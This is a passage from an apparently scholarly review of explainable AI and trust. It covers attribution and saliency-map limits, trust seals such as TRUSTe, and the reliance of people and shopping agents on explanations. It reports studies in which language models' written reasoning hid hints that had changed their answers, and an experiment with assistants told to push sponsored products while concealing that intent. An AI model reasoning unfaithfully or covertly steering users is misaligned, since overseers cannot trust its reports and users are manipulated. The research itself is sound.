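A counterfactual explanation distinguishes the two vehicles. The program takes a case and a different output, and searches for the smallest change to the case that would produce that output. For vehicle A, the result might read "without the left sensor's signal, the vehicle would not have braked". For vehicle B, losing that signal would have halved the braking. The program can verify each statement by running the model on the altered case, so the user can safely infer what the model does in that one case.

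Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, describe how researchers judge counterfactuals. Validity is the share that reach the intended output, proximity is their distance from the original case, and sparsity is the number of features they change. An explanation can score well on all three and still leave out much of what matters. In vehicle A, the left and right signals are equally necessary, but a user who sees only the statement about the left one may not realise this. The change may also be impossible to make in isolation. A loan applicant who takes a better-paid job changes both their income and their length of employment, and the model may respond to both.

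### Attribution and guessing

The two vehicles illustrate a general result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can tell from an attribution how the output responds when one feature changes. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a doctor whether the watermark on an X-ray affects a network's output.

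Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends on its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a common method for images. If the model could be any member of a moderately flexible family, such as neural networks of reasonable size, then every test that uses only the attribution obeys

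specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of correctly ruling out one that is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed, whatever it is, and changes the model far from the case until the attribution has any chosen value. This works because the attribution depends on a baseline that lies partly outside the neighbourhood the user cares about.

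The guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, so the theorem doesn't rule out that attributions work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to guess how the outputs would respond to changes in the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing, though the researchers treated single pixels as features, and larger patches might give better results.

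Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone do not justify this conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was false.

Their remedy is to query the model directly. Four trial runs show fully how the two-sensor vehicles brake. For a model with ten features and an output that cannot change too steeply, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a small sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An engineer can do this for a few well-chosen questions before the convoy leaves, but a supervisor at a junction cannot.

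### Heat maps and networks that have learned nothing

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours each part of the picture by its importance. The program needs the image, the network and the label to explain. The simplest version is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the label's score S would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients averages this slope along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between them:

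E(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Grad-CAM works from the network's last image-processing layer and marks broader regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network, which gives crisp outlines.

If the map for a detection highlights a parked truck, the supervisor will naturally infer that the network responded to the truck. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those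 of a properly trained one.

Randomising the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, as it should, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The positive and negative values in Integrated Gradients maps soon lost all correlation with the originals, yet a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because the method multiplies by the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues produced strikingly similar pictures with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A map that traces the truck neatly may therefore reflect the photograph more than the network.

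*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualifies this result by showing that the outcome depends on the images and the task. In its modified check, each picture contains two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passes by highlighting the right object, which makes its original failure seem less serious. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeats the randomisation and finds, in line with the original results, that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to it.

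Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new kind of image classifier. Passing it is a modest achievement, however, because even a picture of pure noise calculated from the weights would change when the weights did.

### When explanations disagree

An engineer who doubts one explanation can run another explanation method on the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed.

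To measure this, the researchers compared the k most important features in each pair of explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Feature agreement is the fraction of top features that two explanations share, so two that share three of their top five score 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both explanations. One study applied six explanation methods to four datasets. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, rank agreement between methods over the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME's and SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, but the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had a correlation of 0.001.

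Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a vehicle computes a caution score as 3 × rainfall + 1 × speed. On a day of average rainfall, the gradient for rainfall is 3, while its Shapley value is 3 × (rainfall − average rainfall) = 0. The gradient measures how quickly more rain would raise the score, while the Shapley value measures how far today's rain moved the score from its average. If both numbers are labelled "importance", a supervisor has no way to reconcile them.

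When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, the practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them. In 86 per cent of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This gives users more consistent explanations, but methods that agree can still mislead. SHAP and the equally weighted sum agree perfectly on vehicle A, yet neither set of weights shows that the vehicle needs both sensors.

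Retraining can also make explanations disagree. If two sensors nearly always fire together, one trained network may rely on the left sensor and an equally accurate one on the right. When retraining replaces one network with the other, a ranking of the sensors by importance must flip, be wrong about one of the networks, or leave the two sensors unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in these conditions. A supervisor who has learned which sensor matters most may therefore need to relearn it after a software update.

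Mainali and Weber reviewed 187 papers, published between 2016 and 2022, that applied a post hoc method and called the resulting model explainable. In 81 per cent of them, the researchers had not evaluated the explanations at all. Even a method that has passed such an evaluation deserves some caution when the party supplying the explanation gains from the user's trust, because people can manipulate explanations.

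### A language model's written reasoning

Software agents built on language models can explain themselves in words. Many write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that reads like a colleague's notes, before giving a final answer. The model uses this text as input when it generates the answer, so the reasoning may help to produce it. The text may also omit a factor that determined the answer.

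Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues in prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the cues. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on two models trained to reason at length. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that earlier researchers had recorded models following a hint while denying that the question contained one.

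Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. If the answer switched to the hinted option, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Among 10,276 such switches, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. The size of the model made little difference, but the kind of hint made a large one:

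| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Opinions and earlier answers were the two influences that the reasoning was least likely to mention, and an agent that reads web pages and remembers past conversations will encounter many of both.

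The absolute figures depend heavily on the test, so a user cannot look up one fixed percentage for a model. Young found an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model may explain the gap. Judging the same 10,276 switches by a different procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

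Users who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4 per cent of cases the hint appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8 per cent it appeared nowhere. Young interprets a similar gap as systematic suppression, but part of it may have a simpler cause that leaves users equally uninformed. The prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and a brief reply has little room for reasons.

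Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself. They argue that any account in words has to compress a vast computation, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. To check whether such reasoning still affected the answer, they replaced it with three dots. The answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, and 60 per cent of the time in one. When they sampled the reasoning 16 times per question, one small model mentioned the professor hint at least once for nearly 90 per cent of questions. Two other models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts hardly raised the rate when the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks.

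They make a fair case that leaving something out does not make the rest of the reasoning a fabrication. But a supervisor usually reads one explanation, not 16. If an agent recommends a route because of a stranger's comment online, and its reasoning mentions only distance and fuel, the supervisor has no reason to discount the recommendation, so the incomplete reasoning is as unhelpful as false reasoning would be.

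*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own reasoning in a separate session. It flagged all 13 of its answers in which people had confirmed a plainly illogical step. The paper takes results like this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But the same check also produced 40 false alarms among 69 questions, so a user who relied on it would reject a great deal of sound reasoning. Much of the apparent awareness may be a tendency to flag reasoning whether or not it is faulty.

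A more dependable approach, which Young attributes to Lyu and colleagues, is to have the language model translate the question into a program that a computer then runs. The program actually produces the answer, and a person can read it as they would a readable model. This works for route planning or arithmetic, but not for tasks that nobody can express as code. The language model may also translate the question incorrectly.

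### Looking inside the network on the user's behalf

Developers with access to a model's weights can search for influences that the written reasoning leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate values into words, to follow traces of a hint that the written reasoning never mentioned. They also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that bypasses it. To illustrate, a developer could give the model the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. If the answer still moves towards the hinted option, the reasoning has carried the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can carry this influence without mentioning the hint.

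Most users cannot run such tests, because they lack the skills or the developer keeps the weights private. At most, they can read about the results, for example in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The report can affect whether someone adopts an agent, but it contains nothing about the particular action the user is looking at. It also falls short of a hard assurance in Israelsen and Ahmed's sense, because no one has specified everything a language model's internal values should represent.

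The user's trust then rests mainly on the developer and on whoever checks the developer's work, so it is closer to institution-based trust than to a belief about the agent's competence. It is better justified if the investigators first planted a known fault and showed that their methods could find it, if they inspected the same version that the user has, and if someone without a stake in sales repeated the work. Finding a fault is stronger evidence than finding none, because inspection methods can miss faults and do not always agree. Zaman and Srivastava compared two tests of whether reasoning mattered, and the model gemma-3-4b-it did relatively well on the test that deleted the reasoning text and relatively badly on the one that made the model unlearn individual steps.

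Inspection by experts helps a supervisor most when it produces a specific warning. If engineers find that the camera network recognises the pursuer's car largely by its headlights, the supervisor can stop relying on the network when the pursuer might be driving with the headlights off. A general assurance from experts that they found no cause for concern does not help the supervisor decide when to take over.

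## What has e-commerce research learned about explanations and trust?

Someone buying from an unfamiliar online shop has to take the seller's word, much as the user of an opaque neural network has to take the developer's. The buyer cannot inspect the goods or watch what the seller does with a card number. If the site recommends a product, the buyer cannot see how the software chose it or whether it favoured the seller's most profitable items. Shops lose sales when these doubts make people hesitate, so researchers were testing explanations and trust signals on consumers more than a decade before LIME and SHAP appeared.

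E-commerce studies usually measure trust with questionnaires about competence, benevolence and integrity, the trusting beliefs from McKnight and Chervany's work. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes how McKnight and colleagues applied these beliefs to online vendors and provided survey questions to measure them.

### Explanations from a shopping adviser

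A recommendation agent of the kind that these researchers studied asks shoppers what they need and prefer, then suggests what to buy. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, built one for a laboratory experiment and tested how three types of explanation affected people's trust in it. A camera shop can serve as an illustration:

- A "how" explanation sets out the agent's reasoning: "You wanted a light camera under $300, so the agent removed the heavier models and ranked the rest by zoom." Using these explanations raised people's belief in the agent's competence and in its benevolence.
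- A "why" explanation gives the purpose of a question or a suggestion: "The agent asks about travel because weight matters more if you carry the camera all day." These raised belief in its benevolence.
- A trade-off explanation tells the shopper what one feature costs in terms of another: "A longer zoom usually means a heavier and more expensive camera." These raised belief in its integrity.

The pattern makes sense because a dishonest salesperson would avoid volunteering the drawbacks of an expensive camera, as the agent does. Different explanations affect different beliefs, so "add an explanation" is too vague an instruction for a designer.

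However, Wang and Benbasat measured beliefs formed when people first used the agent, and such beliefs cannot show whether the agent deserved them. One camera shop's agent might rank cameras purely by how well they fit the shopper's answers, while another's also adds a hidden bonus for models with a high profit margin. Both agents could display the three explanations above, and every sentence would be true. If the explanations raised belief in benevolence equally in both shops, shoppers would be wrong about the second. An experiment could detect this by giving some people the biased agent and checking whether they trusted it less.

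Wang's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, connects these beliefs to what people plan to do. Trust increased their intention to adopt an agent, partly because they found a trusted agent more useful. The thesis also suggests that explanations and extra decision support are worthwhile when using them takes little additional effort.

Two later experiments examined where these beliefs come from. Wang and Benbasat (2008), in *Attributions of Trust in Decision Support Technologies*, asked people to write down why they trusted or distrusted an agent. Higher trust was associated with understanding how the agent worked, good experiences of using it, a general disposition to trust, and "calculative" reasons, which in trust research concern what the other party stands to gain or lose by cheating. Lower trust was associated with bad experiences and also with calculative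 reasons, so some shoppers do think about incentives without prompting.

In *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs*, Wang and Benbasat (2016) compared how an agent's performance and its perceived transparency affected shoppers' trusting beliefs. Performance covered the quality of the advice, the effort of using the agent, and how much the agent restricted the way shoppers chose. Performance affected only belief in the agent's competence. Perceived transparency affected all three trusting beliefs, and it improved belief in competence partly by making the advice seem better.

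Transparency therefore matters a lot. Good advice apparently convinces people that an agent is able but not that it is on their side, so they judge its motives by how open it seems. But a user can find an unfaithful explanation perfectly clear, as the tests of language models' written reasoning showed, and would then mistake an agent that lacks benevolence for a benevolent one because it seems transparent.

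The evidence from real shops also consists mostly of users' perceptions. *Recommendation quality, transparency, and website quality for trust-building in recommendation agents* (Nilashi, Jannach and colleagues, 2016) surveyed users of two popular shopping sites. Transparency was as important to trust as the quality of the recommendations, and the general quality of the website also contributed. Respondents rated all of these themselves, and the study did not independently measure the quality of the recommendations. If the link with website quality is causal, a shop could increase trust in its recommendations by redesigning its pages, just as repainting the rusty vehicle might increase trust in its planner.

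### Persuading people and helping them choose

People can check whether a film or book recommendation deserved their trust by finding out whether they like the item. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, worked with MovieLens, a site that predicts how much someone will like a film from the ratings of "neighbours", other users with similar tastes. They showed 78 users 21 explanations for a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film.

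A simple bar chart of the neighbours' ratings, with the good ratings in one group and the bad ratings in another, was the most persuasive. A plain statement of how often MovieLens had been right also did well. Some elaborate displays did worse than no explanation. The researchers looked for evidence that explanations helped people pick films they would enjoy, but found none.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, separate these two effects as "promotion" and "satisfaction". Promotion is convincing someone to take an item, and satisfaction is helping them judge it accurately. Their test had people rate a book from its explanation alone, then rate it again after reading about the book itself. The measure is the difference:

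error = rating from the explanation − rating after seeing the item

If a reader rates a book 5 based on a bar chart and 3 after seeing the book, the error is +2, but a shop that counts sales would record this overestimate as a success.

The bar chart of neighbours' ratings, which had worked best for selling films, led people to overestimate how much they would like the books. Two other styles produced more accurate estimates. One listed words from the book's description that matched the reader's tastes, and the other listed which of the reader's own earlier ratings had most influenced the recommendation. The chart was faithful, since that kind of recommendation did come from neighbours' ratings, but it gave readers little to judge the book by.

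The second rating is only an estimate, because reading about a book is a weak substitute for reading it. Even so, comparing the two ratings is the most useful experimental design from the research on recommendations. A supervisor could rate the convoy vehicle's plans from its explanations, then rate them again after seeing how they turned out in simulation. An explanation that raised the first ratings of good and bad plans alike would fail this test, even if people liked it.

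Language models make it easy to produce explanations at scale. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025) compared generic explanations of film recommendations with ones that a model had adapted to the viewer's context. They ran a pre-registered experiment with 759 people and interviewed 30. The outcomes were how well the explanations met people's perceived needs and whether people intended to watch the film, which is a measure of promotion. A language model can make even a film that the viewer will dislike sound appealing, so the error that Bilgic and Mooney measured deserves at least as much attention as it did in 2005.

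### Trust seals and adverse selection

Shops can also try to gain trust by displaying a trust seal, a badge that a certifier lets a website use after checking it against some standard. The best-known certifiers in the 2000s were TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with these certifiers' seals were safer than sites without them.

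The evidence came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and recorded what happened. It gave each web form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, applied its ratings to about half a million of the most visited sites:

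| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Share with the seal | Share without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the least suitable people, as when bad drivers are the most eager to buy car insurance. A seal is especially valuable to sites that people have reason to doubt, so these sites will apply for one and get it if the certifier checks carelessly.

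Edelman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when a seal is good news. Seeing a seal should raise a buyer's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, the TRUSTe seal was more common among untrustworthy sites. It appeared on 50 of 13,198 of them (0.38 per cent), compared with 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17 per cent). A buyer who knew these figures would be 97.5 per cent confident in a popular site before seeing the seal and 94.6 per cent confident afterwards.

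TRUSTe's disadvantage remained when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads. This comparison addressed the possible objection that certified sites tend to be complex and can fail automated tests in more ways. The disadvantage also remained after adjustments for a site's popularity and type.

TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. It earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from applicants it turned away. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a change to any member's practices. Its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

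Edelman suggests that buyers learn slowly, so a seal's honest early members build a reputation that later, worse members use up. If buyers learned quickly, a seal like this would lose its value and disappear. TRUSTe's membership fits this account. None of its 28 sites in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 sites in January 2006. This is lower than 5.4 per cent apparently because it includes certified sites outside the most visited half-million. The trend is less certain than the main comparison because Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

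### TRUSTe's defence and the settlement

In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. Of four certified sites that Edelman had singled out, two had left the programme, a third was on the membership list by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new certification.

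Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the two departed members had kept their certification for at least 8 and 13 months while their practices were "bad all along". In a test, one of them had generated 485 emails a week to a single address. The supposed listing error had lasted at least 17 months for some related sites.

TRUSTe was right that its seal and SiteAdvisor's tests measured different things. The seal covered disclosure and choice in the handling of personal data, and a site could meet TRUSTe's rules while sending its users excessive email. But the seal could still mislead buyers, who are unlikely to know which promises a trust badge at the checkout covers. A supervisor could similarly take a proof that a vehicle obeys its speed limit as a sign that the vehicle is safe in general.

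BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe, which relied mostly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman credits this for BBBOnLine's better result, but the evidence is weak. SiteAdvisor found three untrustworthy sites among BBBOnLine's 287, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, and the difference is not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the advantage holds among complex sites, but the printed estimate for those sites is negative and also not significant. Strictness also limited the programme's reach. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

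In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised, and that it had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. According to a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said it had missed less than 10 per cent of its reviews.

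MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that consumer groups called the sum "far too low to deter future violations". The agency replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies sites. The case was about skipped reviews, so it does not confirm Edelman's percentages, but it gives buyers a reason to ask when a certifier last checked a site, which a badge does not normally show.

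### Seals raise sales anyway

*The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* reports strong evidence, from a randomised field experiment covering 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer, that showing a seal made people more likely to buy. In *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, Özpolat and Jank (2015) analysed more than 250,000 transactions from randomised experiments at 493 retailers. They found that seals worked best for small retailers and new shoppers, and that displaying more than two could reduce completed purchases.

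The experiments randomly assigned who saw a seal, so they are good evidence that seals change behaviour, which most of the questionnaire studies cannot provide. But a large seal provider ran the experiments in both cases, and they measured purchases, not whether buyers received the goods or were sent spam afterwards. Seals had the most influence on people who knew least about the shop. These people would benefit most from honest evidence and can be harmed most by a misleading badge.

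Scepticism about seals can also do harm. In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024, *Why so skeptical?*) found that when a seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility, participants became sceptical, inferred that the website was trying to manipulate them, and trusted it less. An honest shop that pays for a discredited seal can therefore lose trust by displaying it, and customers may wrongly stay away.

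Lins and colleagues draw on signalling theory, which holds that a seal must be hard or expensive enough to get that low-quality providers don't use it. A high fee alone isn't enough, because a site that makes its money from spyware can pay $7,999 as easily as an honest one and may get more in return. Users can tell the two apart by the seal only if the inspection is harder for the spyware site to pass.

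### From the checkout to the control room

Designers of autonomous systems can apply the finding that different explanations affect different beliefs, and can use Bilgic and Mooney's test almost unchanged. Edelman's inequality also applies to any assurance. If a vehicle is as likely to display a green light before a mission that will fail as before one that will succeed, the light is worthless, however it affects the supervisor's confidence.

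The seller's incentives apply less directly to autonomous systems. A shop profits as soon as a customer trusts it enough to buy, whether or not that trust is deserved, and loses only later if the customer returns the item or stops shopping there. An army that owns a convoy vehicle has good reason to want the vehicle's supervisor to reject a bad route. The company that sold the vehicle may have different interests, particularly if it charges for each mission or publishes the only performance figures. A supervisor therefore needs to know who designed the explanation, and whether that party gains from approvals or from good outcomes.

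The stakes differ even more. Let p be the chance that a system is right, G the gain from relying on it when it is right, and L the loss from relying on it when it is wrong. Relying on it pays, on average, when

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L)

A shopper who could save $20 and might lose $40 should buy if the chance of an honest deal is above 40/60, or 67 per cent. If a refund would limit the loss to $10, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. For a supervisor who considers losing the convoy a thousand times worse than an unnecessary delay, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. Of the TRUSTe sites, 94.6 per cent were trustworthy, which is well above the shopper's threshold but far below the supervisor's. Shoppers can sensibly act on weak evidence, so their responses to a badge or a friendly explanation are a poor guide to what should satisfy someone whose mistakes are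 irreversible.

Findings about initial trust are also a poor guide to trust after long use. Wang and Benbasat studied people meeting an agent for the first time, and Özpolat and Jank found that seals matter less to experienced shoppers, who have other evidence to use. A supervisor who works with the same vehicle for months will likewise rely more on its record and less on first impressions. But rare failures can take a long time to appear. A vehicle that fails in 3 per cent of missions still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so even a long record of success doesn't rule out a failure rate that the supervisor needs to know about.

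### Software that shops for its user

Shopping software increasingly fits the definition of an autonomous system, since some agents now choose a product and pay for it themselves. In the 2026 holiday season, however, people used AI for advice far more than for buying. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one in 6,150 orders. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. This is lower than Manic's figure of more than half, but it counts only shoppers who started with AI, not everyone who used it at some point.

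Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to American retail sites on Cyber Monday was 91 per cent higher than a year earlier. AI agents make few purchases, and Muse, Meta's personal agent, accounts for 53 per cent of their orders, according to data from the fraud-prevention company Forter cited in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

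Retailers have a commercial reason to encourage this. The Agile Brand Guide also reports that sales grew 69 per cent faster at brands with their own AI shopping agents than at traditional retailers, though those brands may have been growing faster anyway. As with seals, the figure does not show whether customers bought things that suited them.

A conversational adviser can hide a seller's influence better than a page of search results, where advertisements are usually labelled. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that uses books to measure this. Some participants use an ordinary search page that ranks sponsored books higher. Others talk to one of three chat assistants. The first lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally, the second is told to persuade people to choose them, and the third is told to do the same while concealing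 its intent.

The experiment records whether people choose a sponsored book, whether they would rather keep it than take a dollar, and whether they notice the bias. Together these measures come closer to testing justified trust than a purchase count does. Someone who chooses the sponsored book, gives it up for a dollar and does not notice the bias has relied on advice that did not serve them. A questionnaire on trusting beliefs might still record that person as a satisfied user.

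When an agent makes the purchase itself, sellers can aim their signals at the agent. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how features of a product listing affect an agent's choice. The table converts some of its September 2025 estimates into multipliers on the odds that the agent picks a product over a given rival. A value of 2 doubles the odds, and a value below 1 reduces them.

| Feature of the listing | Default instructions | Told to ignore position | Told to ignore position and prioritise price |
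| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row of the page | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "Overall pick" badge | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Price 10% higher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The agent was slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, as a wary shopper might be. But an "overall pick" badge, a kind of trust seal, raised a product's odds of being chosen almost ninefold. Whether that served the user depends on how the marketplace awards the badge, so Edelman's question about certifiers also applies when the buyer is software. The agent's preference for the top row is harder to defend, because a product's position on the page is not part of its quality. Telling the agent to ignore position weakened the effect but did not remove it.

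Telling it to prioritise price as well almost removed the badge's influence, so a user can change what influences the purchase with a short instruction. But a user who sees only the finished order has no sign that the badge played a part, and so wouldn't know that the instruction is needed. The effects also change over time. In August 2025, under the default instructions, the multiplier had been 6.7 for the badge and 1.4 for the top row.

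## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

In most experiments on explanations, a system recommends an answer to a question and a person decides whether to accept it. Some participants also see an explanation. The convoy supervisor makes a similar decision whenever the vehicle proposes a route and waits for approval. An explanation helps if the supervisor then approves more of the good routes and fewer of the bad ones. Many researchers have instead measured whether explanations make people trust the system more.

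### Stated trust and actual reliance

Dzindolet and colleagues, whose feedback raised people's stated trust without a matching change in reliance, also tested a simple kind of explanation. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated detector. Once they had seen the detector make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might make mistakes made them trust it and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted, so a higher score on a trust questionnaire would not have shown whether they were right to trust the detector.

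*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation between explainability and trust, about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for about 4 per cent of the differences in trust.

Even this modest figure is hard to interpret. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computing papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". They kept 90 of 1,305 records, dropping studies that lacked basic statistics or used faulty methods. But 30 of the 90 measured trust with methods such as interviews and observation, and 17 were mainly about data governance and ethics. Atf and Lewis do not say which correlation they took from each study, so "explainability" might mean in one study that people saw an explanation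 and in another that they rated the system as clear. The results also varied far more than chance would produce (I² = 78 per cent), so the average may not describe any particular kind of explanation.

Even a much stronger correlation would not show that explanations help the supervisor choose between good and bad routes, because trust in both could rise equally.

### Two measures and a hundred decisions

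Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed separate measures for following right advice and resisting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe how they work. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers look only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

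relative AI reliance = times people switched to right advice / times they were wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times people kept their right answer / times they were right and the advice was wrong

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because a person who accepts advice that matches their own answer may not have judged the advice.

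Suppose a person and a system each answer 100 questions, and the person then sees the system's answers, first without explanations and then with them. When both start out right or both start out wrong, seeing the system's answer doesn't change whether the person is right.

| Who is right at first | Decisions | Right in the end, no explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
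| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the system | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the person | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 81 |

With explanations, accuracy rises from 79 to 81 per cent. Relative AI reliance, which measures how often the person drops a wrong answer for correct advice, rises from 12/20 to 18/20. But relative self-reliance falls from 7/10 to 3/10, so the person now gives up a right answer for a wrong one seven times instead of three.

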